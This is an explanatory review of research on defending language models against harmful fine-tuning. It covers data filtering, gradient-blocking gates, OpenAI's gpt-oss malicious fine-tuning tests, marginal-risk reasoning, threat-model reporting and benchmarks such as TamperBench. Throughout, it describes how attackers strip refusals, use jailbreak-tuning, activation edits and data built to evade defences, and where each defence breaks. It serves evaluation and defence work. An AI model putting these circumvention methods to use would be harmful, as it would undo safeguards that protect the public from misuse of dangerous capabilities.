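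Multiple-choice scores can also be misleading. On the original WMDP-Bio, a model that always chose the longest answer would score 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and added a second version of the test in which the model never sees the list of options. One attack, which altered the models' activations directly, worked surprisingly well on the first version but not on the second, so it may have brought out test-taking tricks more than knowledge of biology.

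Filtering appears much less protective when measured by how little data it takes to restore the missing knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text, a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge, out of the pretraining data of models with up to about one billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the models on medical articles and counted the tokens each needed to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model. The largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used about 3,000 times as many in their attack.

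The two results can both be right. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their vocabulary and style, long before it can answer an exam question. The models and filters also differed. A developer who reports that a model "withstood 300 million tokens" should say what the model still couldn't do after that training.

Glarou and Jaggi also strengthened filtering by adding one step after every 50 ordinary pretraining steps to lower the probability the model assigned to the discarded medical documents. The largest model then needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as with filtering alone, while the smallest needed three times as many. The suppression slightly worsened the largest model's predictions of general text and harmed its performance in biology somewhat more. Two million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the tokens used in its pretraining.

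### Filtering larger models

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, so a useful article with one medical paragraph keeps the rest of its text. They compared each filtered model with an unfiltered model that predicted medical text equally well. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, used about 7,000 times as much computation as its unfiltered match with token filtering, and 30 times as much with document filtering. Both ratios grew with model size.

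They also tested whether a model ignorant of a subject would fail to recognise requests it ought to refuse, a common worry about filtering. Models with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did.

Data filtering had disappointing results for a much larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI filtered the model's data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as its general ability would predict, and OpenAI's o4-mini, which had the full biology datasets and similar general ability, did no better.

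A model trained on a fact 50 times instead of 100 will probably still learn it, so halving the amount of biology in the training data isn't the same as removing the dangerous part. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude that filtering can work but may depend on how the developer does it. Developers often don't publish how much data they filtered, which makes the results hard to compare.

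### What filtering can't prevent

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

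This matters because many AI systems can search the web and add what they find to the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is easy to find, a person could find it without the model. That's fair for a single fact, but less convincing when the model reads several papers and works out why an experiment failed. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in their maliciously tuned biology model to web browsing and the removal of refusals.

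Filtering also does little to protect a model's refusals from fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained after filtering out toxic and harmful text, and found that they were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. A model whose training data had been filtered for biology could therefore still write scam messages once somebody removed its refusals. Filtering out hacking knowledge raises a different problem, because the same knowledge helps people defend their systems.

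### Keeping some parameters out of reach

A developer can instead leave the knowledge in the released model and protect some of its parameters, as *Gradient Immunity* assumes. The developer might encrypt the protected part, merge it with neighbouring layers or combine it with the rest of the model only at run time. The paper assumes that the attacker has one graphics processor and about 100 harmful examples.

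The protected part is a gate after the model's last main layer. It should leave the model's answers unchanged but stop harmful training examples from changing the layers before it. To build it, the developer runs a set of harmful questions and answers through the model and records the hidden states, the lists of numbers that leave the last layer. It then looks for directions that none of these hidden states use, known as their null space. If the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors along those directions, the gate uses the matrix

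W = VVᵀ

which gives hW = 0 for every recorded harmful state h. For each new training example, the gate computes

r(h) = ‖hW‖ / ‖h‖

and sets the gradient to zero if r(h) is at or below a threshold τ.

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers and all the recorded harmful ones lie along (1, 0). The null space is then the direction (0, 1). A harmless state of (3, 4) gives hW = (0, 4) and r = 4/5 = 0.8, so the model can learn from that example. A new harmful state of (5, 0.01) gives r = 0.002, so a threshold of 0.003 would block it. The thresholds in the experiments ranged from 0.0004 to 0.0046.

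The design also includes a layer that rescales each hidden state:

O(h) = (hWhᵀ)h

The gradient of this layer vanishes when hW = 0, which is the original idea behind the method. A second layer then reverses the rescaling so that the model's answers don't change. But if the two layers cancel exactly, the chain rule implies that together they pass the gradient through unchanged. The threshold rule must therefore do the blocking, and it works only if the attacker's own training software applies it.

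#### Results and the assumption behind them

The table shows attack success rates after fine-tuning on harmful examples from three collections. Antibody serves as a comparison because it also prepares the model before release. The last column gives the share of harmless training examples that the gate let through.

| Model and harmful data | Before attack | After, no defence | After, Antibody | After, gate | Harmless examples let through |
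|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, JailbreakBench | 4% | 55% | 4% | 4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B, HarmBench | 5% | 29% | 19% | 5% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B, BeaverTails | 7% | 21.5% | 13.5% | 7% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JailbreakBench | 1% | 74% | 0% | 1% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 4% | 37% | 13% | 4% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTails | 3.5% | 78% | 7% | 3.5% | 69% |

The gate kept every success rate unchanged, which the test setup helps explain. The attack trained only layers in front of the gate, and the gate blocked every harmful example, so the model had nothing to learn from. On JailbreakBench and HarmBench, the attacker used the same 100 examples that the developer had used to build the gate. On BeaverTails, the developer had set the gate's threshold to cover the attacker's examples.

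A real attacker would probably have different examples. *Gradient Immunity* reports that other harmful examples from the same collection also tended to have low values of r, but warns that small changes in the form of the data can let examples through. The model then starts to learn from them, and the gate becomes worse at recognising the rest. In a separate test, the researchers kept training a protected model on harmless data unlike the data used to set the threshold. Afterwards, the gate still blocked every harmful example at the two lower learning rates but none at the highest.

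The method also can't cover many harmful examples at once. An exact null space disappeared after 13 to 91 examples, depending on the model and data. An approximate version covered about 200 harmful examples without blocking harmless ones, but with 500 it blocked up to 40% of the harmless ones.

All of this assumes that the attacker can't delete, bypass, replace or separately retrain the protected part. *Gradient Immunity* excludes such attacks on the grounds that they require far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning, but it doesn't measure how much more. Because the gate doesn't change the model's answers, an attacker who removed it would still get the same answers. The researchers propose merging the gate with the computation that follows to make it harder to remove, but they describe their attempt as preliminary. Until someone tests the merged gate, the results support using the gate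 only against attackers who don't tamper with it.

#### Whether this is still an open-weight release

A partly protected model still counts as open-weight if the download includes the protected part, even when that part is hard to change. The protection then lasts only until someone works out how to undo it. If the developer encrypts that part or keeps it on its own server, the model is no longer fully open because some of its weights are unavailable.

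A more practical test is whether the developer can still withdraw the model, which it can if it keeps a necessary component on its own server. That is good for safety, but a hospital that chose open weights to avoid depending on an outside company would lose that independence. It seems clearer to call such a model partly protected and to state which parameters users can't change.

### Testing the worst case: gpt-oss

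OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 with all its weights available. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. They point out that developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is weak evidence about a version that somebody has retrained.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the release decision involved asking whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. In OpenAI's safety framework, a model has High capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could already get, in creating known biological threats.

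Wallace and colleagues assumed a much stronger attacker than *Gradient Immunity* does, with technical skill, access to specialist data and millions of dollars for computing. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss but not build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers made one version that no longer refused requests and trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because the model was far from OpenAI's High level for that risk.

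They compared these versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. For biology, they also compared them with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, took part in some of the testing.

| Tests | Maliciously tuned gpt-oss and o3 | Maliciously tuned gpt-oss and open models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | One point better on one test, worse on three | Generally the best, though some differences were within the noise |
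| Biology, SecureBio's four tests | About the same on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |
| Cybersecurity | No better on any test | Not compared |

Every model scored zero without hints on the hardest cybersecurity tests, which simulate an attack on a network. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area, even after malicious fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing it might add a small amount of biological capability but would not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI then released the model.

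This is good evidence about an attacker with OpenAI's 2025 methods, though "worst case" is too strong. Wallace and colleagues say that larger datasets, better tools or additional pretraining might have produced a more dangerous model. The comparison with o3 also doesn't show how gpt-oss compared with OpenAI's most capable system, since the company was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology.

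Outside reviewers examined the method before the release. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent and part of the sixth. But OpenAI limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR also wasn't asked to consider an organisation with more resources than the assumed attacker, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the result.

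### Marginal risk and a moving baseline

The conclusion about gpt-oss depends partly on marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this as the extra risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Suppose attackers can already download a model that scores 70 on some measure of dangerous capability, and a new model scores 72 after malicious fine-tuning. Withholding the new model would keep attackers from gaining two points, but honest users would lose all its benefits. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI did for its earlier releases because a developer can do little about an open model after releasing it.

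They did not maliciously fine-tune the competing open models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could do with those models. This error is a cautious one because it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. However, scores may not capture everything that matters to an attacker. A model that is cheaper to run or easier to fine-tune could increase risk without scoring higher.

A more serious objection is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If the best open model scores 70 and five successive releases each add two points, the score reaches 80. Even if 80 is the level at which novices could make a weapon, the fifth developer can still call its marginal risk small because its model added only two points. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

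The baseline of existing open models changed during the gpt-oss assessment. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so its tests compared gpt-oss with only one of the three open models. Since August 2025, other developers have been able to include gpt-oss in that baseline. Thinking Machines relied on a similar comparison with existing open models when it assessed Inkling in 2026. One careless release could make every later release of similar capability look harmless, because its weights can't be recalled.

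A comparison can also become outdated as people find better ways to use the same model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a comparison made at release can't determine how much harm the model will cause, since later fine-tuning can weaken its safeguards further. A model that adds two points today may add more once somebody gives it better search tools or specialist data.

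The same reasoning applies to filtering. If one developer removes dangerous biology from its model but an equally capable unfiltered model is available, an attacker will download the unfiltered one. Filtering protects the public most when the developers of all the leading open models do it, or when the filtered model would otherwise be the most dangerous one available.

A developer could avoid the problem of small steps by also setting a fixed ceiling, releasing a model only if the marginal risk was small and the maliciously tuned version stayed below a stated level of capability. OpenAI's High category works somewhat like this. But when METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI said it had internal thresholds for biology and chemistry but did not share them, so outsiders can't check how close gpt-oss came.

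## How an evaluation should state its threat model

Research on defences is also hard to judge because papers often report many results without stating who ran the training, what the attacker could change or how many tries the attacker had.

### Six published threat models

The table compares the threat models of six methods from earlier sections, using the budgets from the main tests. The last column lists an important detail missing from each statement of the threat model, though the paper may give it elsewhere.

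| Method | Who trains | What the attacker controls | Harmful share of the training data | Budget | When the defender acts | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Antibody* | Provider | The upload | A mixture; 20% in the main test | 1,000 examples | Before and during training | Whether the tuned weights leave the host |
| Surgery, Liu and colleagues | Provider | The upload | 0% to 20% | 1,000 examples | During training | Who sets the learning rate |
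| SAFEHOLD, Tian and colleagues | Provider | The upload | Up to 100% | 300 examples, 600 updates | During training | Whether the attacker knows the provider's safety requests |
| Hybrid perturbation, Akram and colleagues | Provider | The upload | An unknown mixture; 100% in the test | 500 examples, one pass | Before training | Who sets the learning rate and the number of epochs |
| *Gradient Immunity* | Attacker | All the training, except of the protected part | 100% | About 100 examples, one graphics processor | Before release | How many steps the attacker may train for |
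| Safety Direction Adapter, Han and Takahashi | A third party, often with an unknown recipe | Only the prompts | Often unknown | Fixed test prompts | After training, before release | How often the attacker may retry a prompt |

None of the six threat models limits the number of attempts. The four that cover hosted training also don't specify whether the attacker knows about the defence, so it isn't clear whether they include a customer who has read the paper and chosen data to get around the defence.

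*Antibody* leaves an important part of its threat model ambiguous. The provider trains the model, and the paper describes the result as "released to the user", which could mean access through an API or a copy of the weights. Liu and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by stating that the tuned model stays on the provider's infrastructure.

The papers also differ in what the defender knows about the attack. *Antibody* requires the customer's harmful examples to differ from the provider's own. The formal set-up of *Gradient Immunity* assumes that the defender's dataset contains the harmful examples the attacker will use, which makes the defender's problem much easier. A reader who compared only the success rates would miss this difference.

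An evaluation should define a successful attack with the same care. *Gradient Immunity* formally counts an attack as successful only if the model starts to fulfil every harmful request in the attacker's set and does at least as well as before on harmless benchmarks. By that definition, an attack would fail if the model complied with 99 of 100 harmful requests. The paper reports ordinary success rates, so the definition doesn't distort its results, but it would be a poor standard for deciding whether to release a model.

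### The immunization conditions

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), an early paper led by Domenic Rosati, proposes four conditions for a defence that has to work when the defender doesn't control the fine-tuning. The main one is resistance. If θ_t is the model after t steps of the attacker's training, and φ is the most harm the defender will accept, resistance requires

harm(θ_t) ≤ φ at every step t

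Strong resistance means that this holds however long the attacker trains. Weak resistance means that it holds until the attacker has used up the budget. The other conditions are:

- Stability: before any attack, the defended model does about as well on harmless tasks as the original. It should also be no easier to jailbreak.
- Generalisation: the defence works against harmful examples that the developer didn't use to build it. A developer could, for instance, leave one category of harm out of the defence and attack with that category.
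- Trainability: honest users can still teach the model a harmless task in about the same number of steps.

The choice of the threshold φ can decide whether a defence passes. The paper suggests setting φ to the harmfulness of the original aligned model before any attack. It also mentions a weaker standard, that the defended model should end up less harmful than an undefended one after the same attack, but doesn't classify meeting it as a defence. When Qi and colleagues mixed refusals into harmful data for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the final harmfulness rate of 23.0% met only the weaker standard, since the rate was 1.8% before the attack. SAFEHOLD's average of 23.1% meets the stricter one, because the original models fulfilled 52.0% of the same requests. A report should therefore give the rate before the attack, the rate after it and the chosen φ.

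The paper treats trainability as optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune is still protected. But if honest users can't adapt a model, they have a good reason to remove the defence, and some may publish a tool to do it. The paper recommends testing trainability on tasks that the model does badly on without fine-tuning. If a model already solves 90% of the test problems, a defence that prevents all learning could still leave its score at 90%.

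The conditions apply to supervised fine-tuning. An evaluation that also covers reinforcement learning or direct edits to the weights has to measure the budget in something other than fine-tuning steps.

### A reporting form

An evaluation that fills in this form gives readers what they need to judge whether its results apply to them.

| Item | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement | Closed hosted service, managed training, partly protected weights or full release | A training-stage defence restrains only people who can't change the training |
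| Attacker's goal | Which outputs count as harmful, and whether the model must stay capable | A damaged model is useless to someone who needs expert help, but may satisfy someone who wants offensive text |
| Access | The data, some settings, the training code or the weights | One exposed setting, such as the number of epochs, can change the result |
| Knowledge of the defence | Nothing, the general method or every detail | An informed attacker can choose data that the defence handles badly |
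| Budget | Examples, tokens, steps, computing time, money and expertise | A defence can look strong in one unit and weak in another |
| Number of attempts | Uploads, training runs and prompts, and whether the result is the best or the average | An attacker may need only one success |
| Defender's powers and timing | What the defender can change, when, and with what data | A reader with fewer powers or less data can't expect the same result |
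| Whether weights leave the host | Never, after a test or from the start | The host can't monitor, repair or withdraw a copy it doesn't hold |

In this form, the SAFEHOLD result would read roughly as follows. On a service that keeps the weights, an attacker made one upload of 300 harmful examples, which were not adapted to the defence. After 600 updates, five coding models fulfilled 23.1% of malicious requests on average. This is less striking than the headline reduction of 72 percentage points, but a provider can use it to judge whether the test resembles its own service.

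#### Budget

Casper and colleagues list tokens, training steps, computation and effort among the ways to measure an attack, and the choice of measure can greatly change how two attacks compare. The attack in SAFEHOLD ran for 600 steps with one example of up to 512 tokens per step, or at most about 307,000 tokens. O'Brien and colleagues' attack on their filtered models ran for 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, making it about 17 times as long in steps but at least about 1,000 times as long in tokens.

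An evaluation should also state how much money and expertise it assumes the attacker has. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A developer who is told that a model withstood 5,000 steps may decide differently about releasing it if they also know that those steps cost $30.

#### Attempts

A list of failed attacks is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose an evaluator tries 40 independently chosen attacks and all of them fail. The highest success rate per attack that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

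1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 7%

If the true rate were 7%, an attacker who tried 100 more attacks of the same kind would almost certainly succeed at least once. The calculation doesn't cover kinds of attack the evaluator never tried.

Results can also depend on who designed the attacks. According to Casper and colleagues, papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but the best defences hold for only several hundred steps when other researchers test them. This can happen without dishonesty, because the inventors may stop looking for attacks once the defence seems to work.

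#### Knowledge of the defence

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* asks researchers to describe the conditions that would break their defence and to try attacks designed with knowledge of that defence. For SAFEHOLD, this would mean testing against a customer who knows the provider's eight safety requests and standard refusal, and chooses data that conflicts with them. SAFEHOLD's researchers took the eight requests from the first 30 entries of a public list and published the refusal, so such a customer is realistic unless each provider picks its own requests and keeps them private. If a defence depends on keeping something secret, the evaluation should state this and report how the defence performs when attackers know the secret.

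### What a host should measure

A host controls the training procedure A, so it needs to know the worst result that a customer can get through that procedure by changing the data D:

worst case for a host = max over uploads D of harm(A_host(θ₀, D))

Here D covers every file that passes the host's data screen, and the evaluation should let the attacker revise the data after each failure. If the host lets customers choose the number of epochs or the learning rate, the search has to include those settings too.

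The host should test its safeguards together, because separate tests can't show how many malicious uploads get past all of them. Suppose the data screen lets through 20% of malicious uploads, and the defended training, tested without the screen, turns 30% of all malicious uploads into harmful models. If the two events are independent, 6% of malicious uploads get past both safeguards. But the true figure could be near 0% if the data that evades the screen is too mild to do much damage, or as high as 20% if the same covert data defeats both safeguards.

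The host should next measure task performance, since customers pay for a model that does their job better. It should compare the defended model with an ordinarily fine-tuned one and with the original, on both short-answer and long-answer tasks. Comparison with the original would catch cases like Goel and colleagues' maths model, which got worse at maths after fine-tuning, with or without the defence.

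The host should collect legitimate jobs that resemble harmful ones, such as content moderation and security training, and report both the number and the rate of those it rejects. A defence that never rejects a job can still fail the customers who submit such jobs by preventing the model from learning.

Cost per job should include waiting time and human review as well as computation.

A developer can also use a fine-tuning service to test a model before releasing its weights. Casper and colleagues note that a developer doing this will usually leave the training data unrestricted to see how people would misuse the model, so attackers have little reason to disguise their data. The results help the developer decide whether to release the weights, but they don't measure how well a service that screens uploads would handle disguised data.

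### What a developer of open weights should measure

With open weights, the attacker chooses both A and D, so the evaluation has to search over both. It also has to rule out attacks that make the model harmful in name only, because the attack has destroyed its abilities. For a budget B, the quantity to report is

H(B) = max of harm(A(θ₀, D)), over every A and D that costs at most B and keeps at least 90% of the model's capability

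Suppose three attacks on a model within the same budget reach harm scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, with capability losses of 60%, 4% and 1%. H(B) is then 0.7, the score of the second attack. The first attack doesn't count because the model lost too much capability, and the third does less harm than the second. A plot of H against B would show whether a defence stops an attacker for ten steps, a thousand steps or the whole test. The plot should also show retained capability at each budget.

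#### TamperBench

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) presents a public toolkit that measures something close to H(B) at a fixed level of effort. It tested 21 open-weight models, five with extra defences, against nine kinds of attack. These included ordinary and harmful fine-tuning, attacks in other languages, hidden triggers, direct changes to a model's internal activations, and jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply with a particular style of prompt. For each pair of model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings.

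Hossain and colleagues measured harm with StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how fully, specifically and convincingly a model complies with harmful requests. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, and kept the most harmful result in which the model's MMLU-Pro score fell by no more than 10% of its starting value.

All 21 models had worst-case harm scores above 0.74. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the strongest attack on 14 of them. An evaluation that used only ordinary harmful fine-tuning would therefore usually have underestimated the danger, though often only slightly. The average score was 0.84 for this form of jailbreak-tuning and 0.82 for ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights.

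The capability limit made a large difference for some models. Without it, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. Such a model might agree to any request but lack the ability to carry out most of them.

The limit compares each model with itself before the attack, so it misses any capability the model lost when the defence was applied. TAR lowered the worst-case harm of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of the difference came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Reporting only harm after the attack would make TAR look like the best of the five defences, so a report has to include the stability condition as well.

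The capability measurements are also somewhat noisy. Hossain and colleagues used 560 MMLU-Pro questions, so a score of 0.45 has a standard error of about 0.02. That score can fall by up to 0.045 before an attack is disqualified, so chance will sometimes decide whether an attack qualifies. Picking the highest harm score from 40 noisy trials also tends to overstate the result. An evaluator can correct for this by retesting the selected model with new requests.

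#### Varied settings and other kinds of attack

An evaluation must vary the training settings because a defence can hold at one learning rate and fail at another, as RepNoise and TAR did in later tests. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends testing learning rates that range from too low for the model to learn anything to high enough to ruin it. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) likewise requires a realistic threat model to let the attacker choose the training settings within a budget. It tests its defence on a hosted service and with open weights, which makes it easier to see how far a result in one setting applies to the other.

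A "worst case" result covers only the attacks the evaluators tried. Casper and colleagues list several other ways to change a model, including pruning (deleting weights), merging it with another model, quantization (storing its weights less precisely) and distillation (training a new model on its answers). They say researchers have not yet studied these adversarially alongside tamper-resistant methods. An evaluation should name the kinds of attack it left out as well as those it ran.

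Developers of open models often publish nothing of this sort. To Casper and colleagues' knowledge, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. They worry that without common tests, developers will miss real dangers or add superficial safeguards that only look good in evaluations.

### What weight-level tests can reveal about closed models

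*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to test a closed model against attacks on its weights, even if outsiders can't access them directly. First, the model may have a fine-tuning service, or someone may steal its weights. Second, these attacks may help predict how the model will respond to new kinds of prompts.

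The second reason is that testers cannot try every prompt, so the worst answer they find is only a lower bound on the worst answer the model could give. Engineers handle a similar problem by testing structures under greater loads than they expect in use. Che and colleagues likewise modify the model's weights or activations, which gives the tester more power than any user of a closed model has.

They trained versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with eight methods for removing knowledge of dangerous biology, then tested them against five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. The prompt attacks stood in for unforeseen attacks, since the models had not been trained to resist them. The table gives, for some of the models, the share of WMDP-Bio questions answered correctly. Guessing would score 25%.

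| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Across all the models, fine-tuning attacks tended to succeed more on the models where prompt attacks also succeeded, and they usually did better than the prompt attacks. If a model withstands a short fine-tuning attack, that is some evidence that it will also withstand unfamiliar prompt attacks. The tampering attacks also took less computation than the best prompt attacks, so a developer can run them often.

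The relationship isn't strong enough to replace prompt tests. For circuit breaking, the 66% tampering result would greatly overestimate what a user could get with prompts. For the undefended model, by contrast, the best prompt attack slightly beat the best tampering attack. TAR seems to have done well partly because it had damaged the model, which often struggled to write fluently. The experiments also used variants of a single eight-billion-parameter model. The "unseen" prompt attacks were all known to researchers, and a future attack could work quite differently.

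A developer that keeps its weights private can still use the tests as a warning. If 16 steps of fine-tuning restore the dangerous knowledge, as happened with the best methods in this study, the developer shouldn't claim to have removed it. It can accurately say that the prompts tested so far don't elicit the knowledge, and that it relies on keeping the weights secure and monitoring use.

### One method, four claims

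Suppose a company invents a defence that freezes six of a model's 32 layers during fine-tuning. Freezing them reduces accuracy on the customer's task from 70% to 68%. The company tests the defence with 500 harmful requests and gets the following made-up attack success rates.

| Invented test | Ordinary training | Frozen layers |
|---|---|---|
| Three benign datasets, average | 12% | 3% |
| Best of 20 malicious uploads, by an attacker who knows which layers the host freezes | 85% | 18% |
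| Further training on harmful data for 100 steps, with no layers frozen | 90% | 90% |

The company can make a different claim in each of four settings:

| Setting | Claim that the results support |
|---|---|
| Malicious customer on a host | If the host enforces the freeze and keeps the weights, an informed attacker with 20 uploads of up to 1,000 examples reached 18%, compared with 85% under ordinary training |
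| Honest team that tunes its own copy | Freezing the layers cut accidental harm from 12% to 3% on three benign datasets and cost two points of task accuracy |
| Downloadable checkpoint | The three tuned models fulfilled an average of 3% of the test requests as published; the result doesn't apply to copies that someone has trained further |
| Attacker who holds the weights | The freeze gave no measured protection, because 100 steps of harmful training reached 90% with or without it |

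The claim about a malicious customer holds only if the host stops each attacker after 20 uploads. A host with no such limit would need a longer test. If the company had tested the method with only one harmful dataset, designed without regard to the freeze, it could claim only that the method withstood an uninformed attacker.

The downloadable checkpoint is the easiest case to misdescribe. The company might advertise it as having "protected safety layers", but freezing is an instruction to the training software, and nothing in the published weights enforces it. An honest team that downloads the model and trains all its layers on company documents may bring back the accidental harm without realising that the safety layers are no longer frozen. The company could reduce this risk by listing those layers publicly and recommending that others freeze them too.

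For the attacker who holds the weights, 100 steps of fine-tuning were enough to show that the defense failed, because the defended model was then as harmful as the undefended one. If its harmfulness rate had reached only 40%, the company would have had to keep training before claiming resistance, and to report how the rate rose with the number of steps.

### Does worst-case testing reject useful methods?

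Most people who fine-tune models aren't trying to make them harmful. Someone could fairly object that a test built around the worst attacker will lead researchers to abandon methods that score poorly on it but would prevent many accidents.

One example in TamperBench is CRL, a defence that extends circuit breaking. After harmful fine-tuning and other malicious attacks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harm score of 0.85 with or without CRL. After benign fine-tuning, it scored 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without. A reader who looked only at the worst case would conclude that CRL does nothing, although it may be useful to a team with no malicious intent.

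Hossain and colleagues also tuned two defences against a weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, which is closer to a careless customer's upload than to a determined attack. Booster cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. A version of TAR cut the score from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full-strength attack, every defended model scored at least 0.82.

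The sensible response is to keep the method and narrow the claim. For Booster, the narrower claim could be that it protected Qwen3-8B well against a short run with a little harmful data but failed against a longer, more harmful one. A host that limits training steps and screens uploads might find that claim useful. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model's weights should go by the result from the longer, more harmful run.

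A paper that claims only to prevent accidents still needs evidence for that claim. A method that fails against a strong attacker may also fail to prevent accidents, and so may one that succeeds against a weak attacker. Antidote, for example, reduced the harmful share when the data for one task included harmful examples, but not when all the data was benign. To support a claim of protection against accidents, researchers should test several kinds of benign dataset, including some that earlier studies have found to erode safety.

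TamperBench uses nine attacks with 40 trials each, or 360 runs per model, which many small teams can't afford. A team that claims only to prevent accidental loss of safety could skip most of these and spend the money on additional benign datasets and repeated runs. It would then have to say plainly, in both the summary and the methods section, that it had not tested against an attacker who has the weights.
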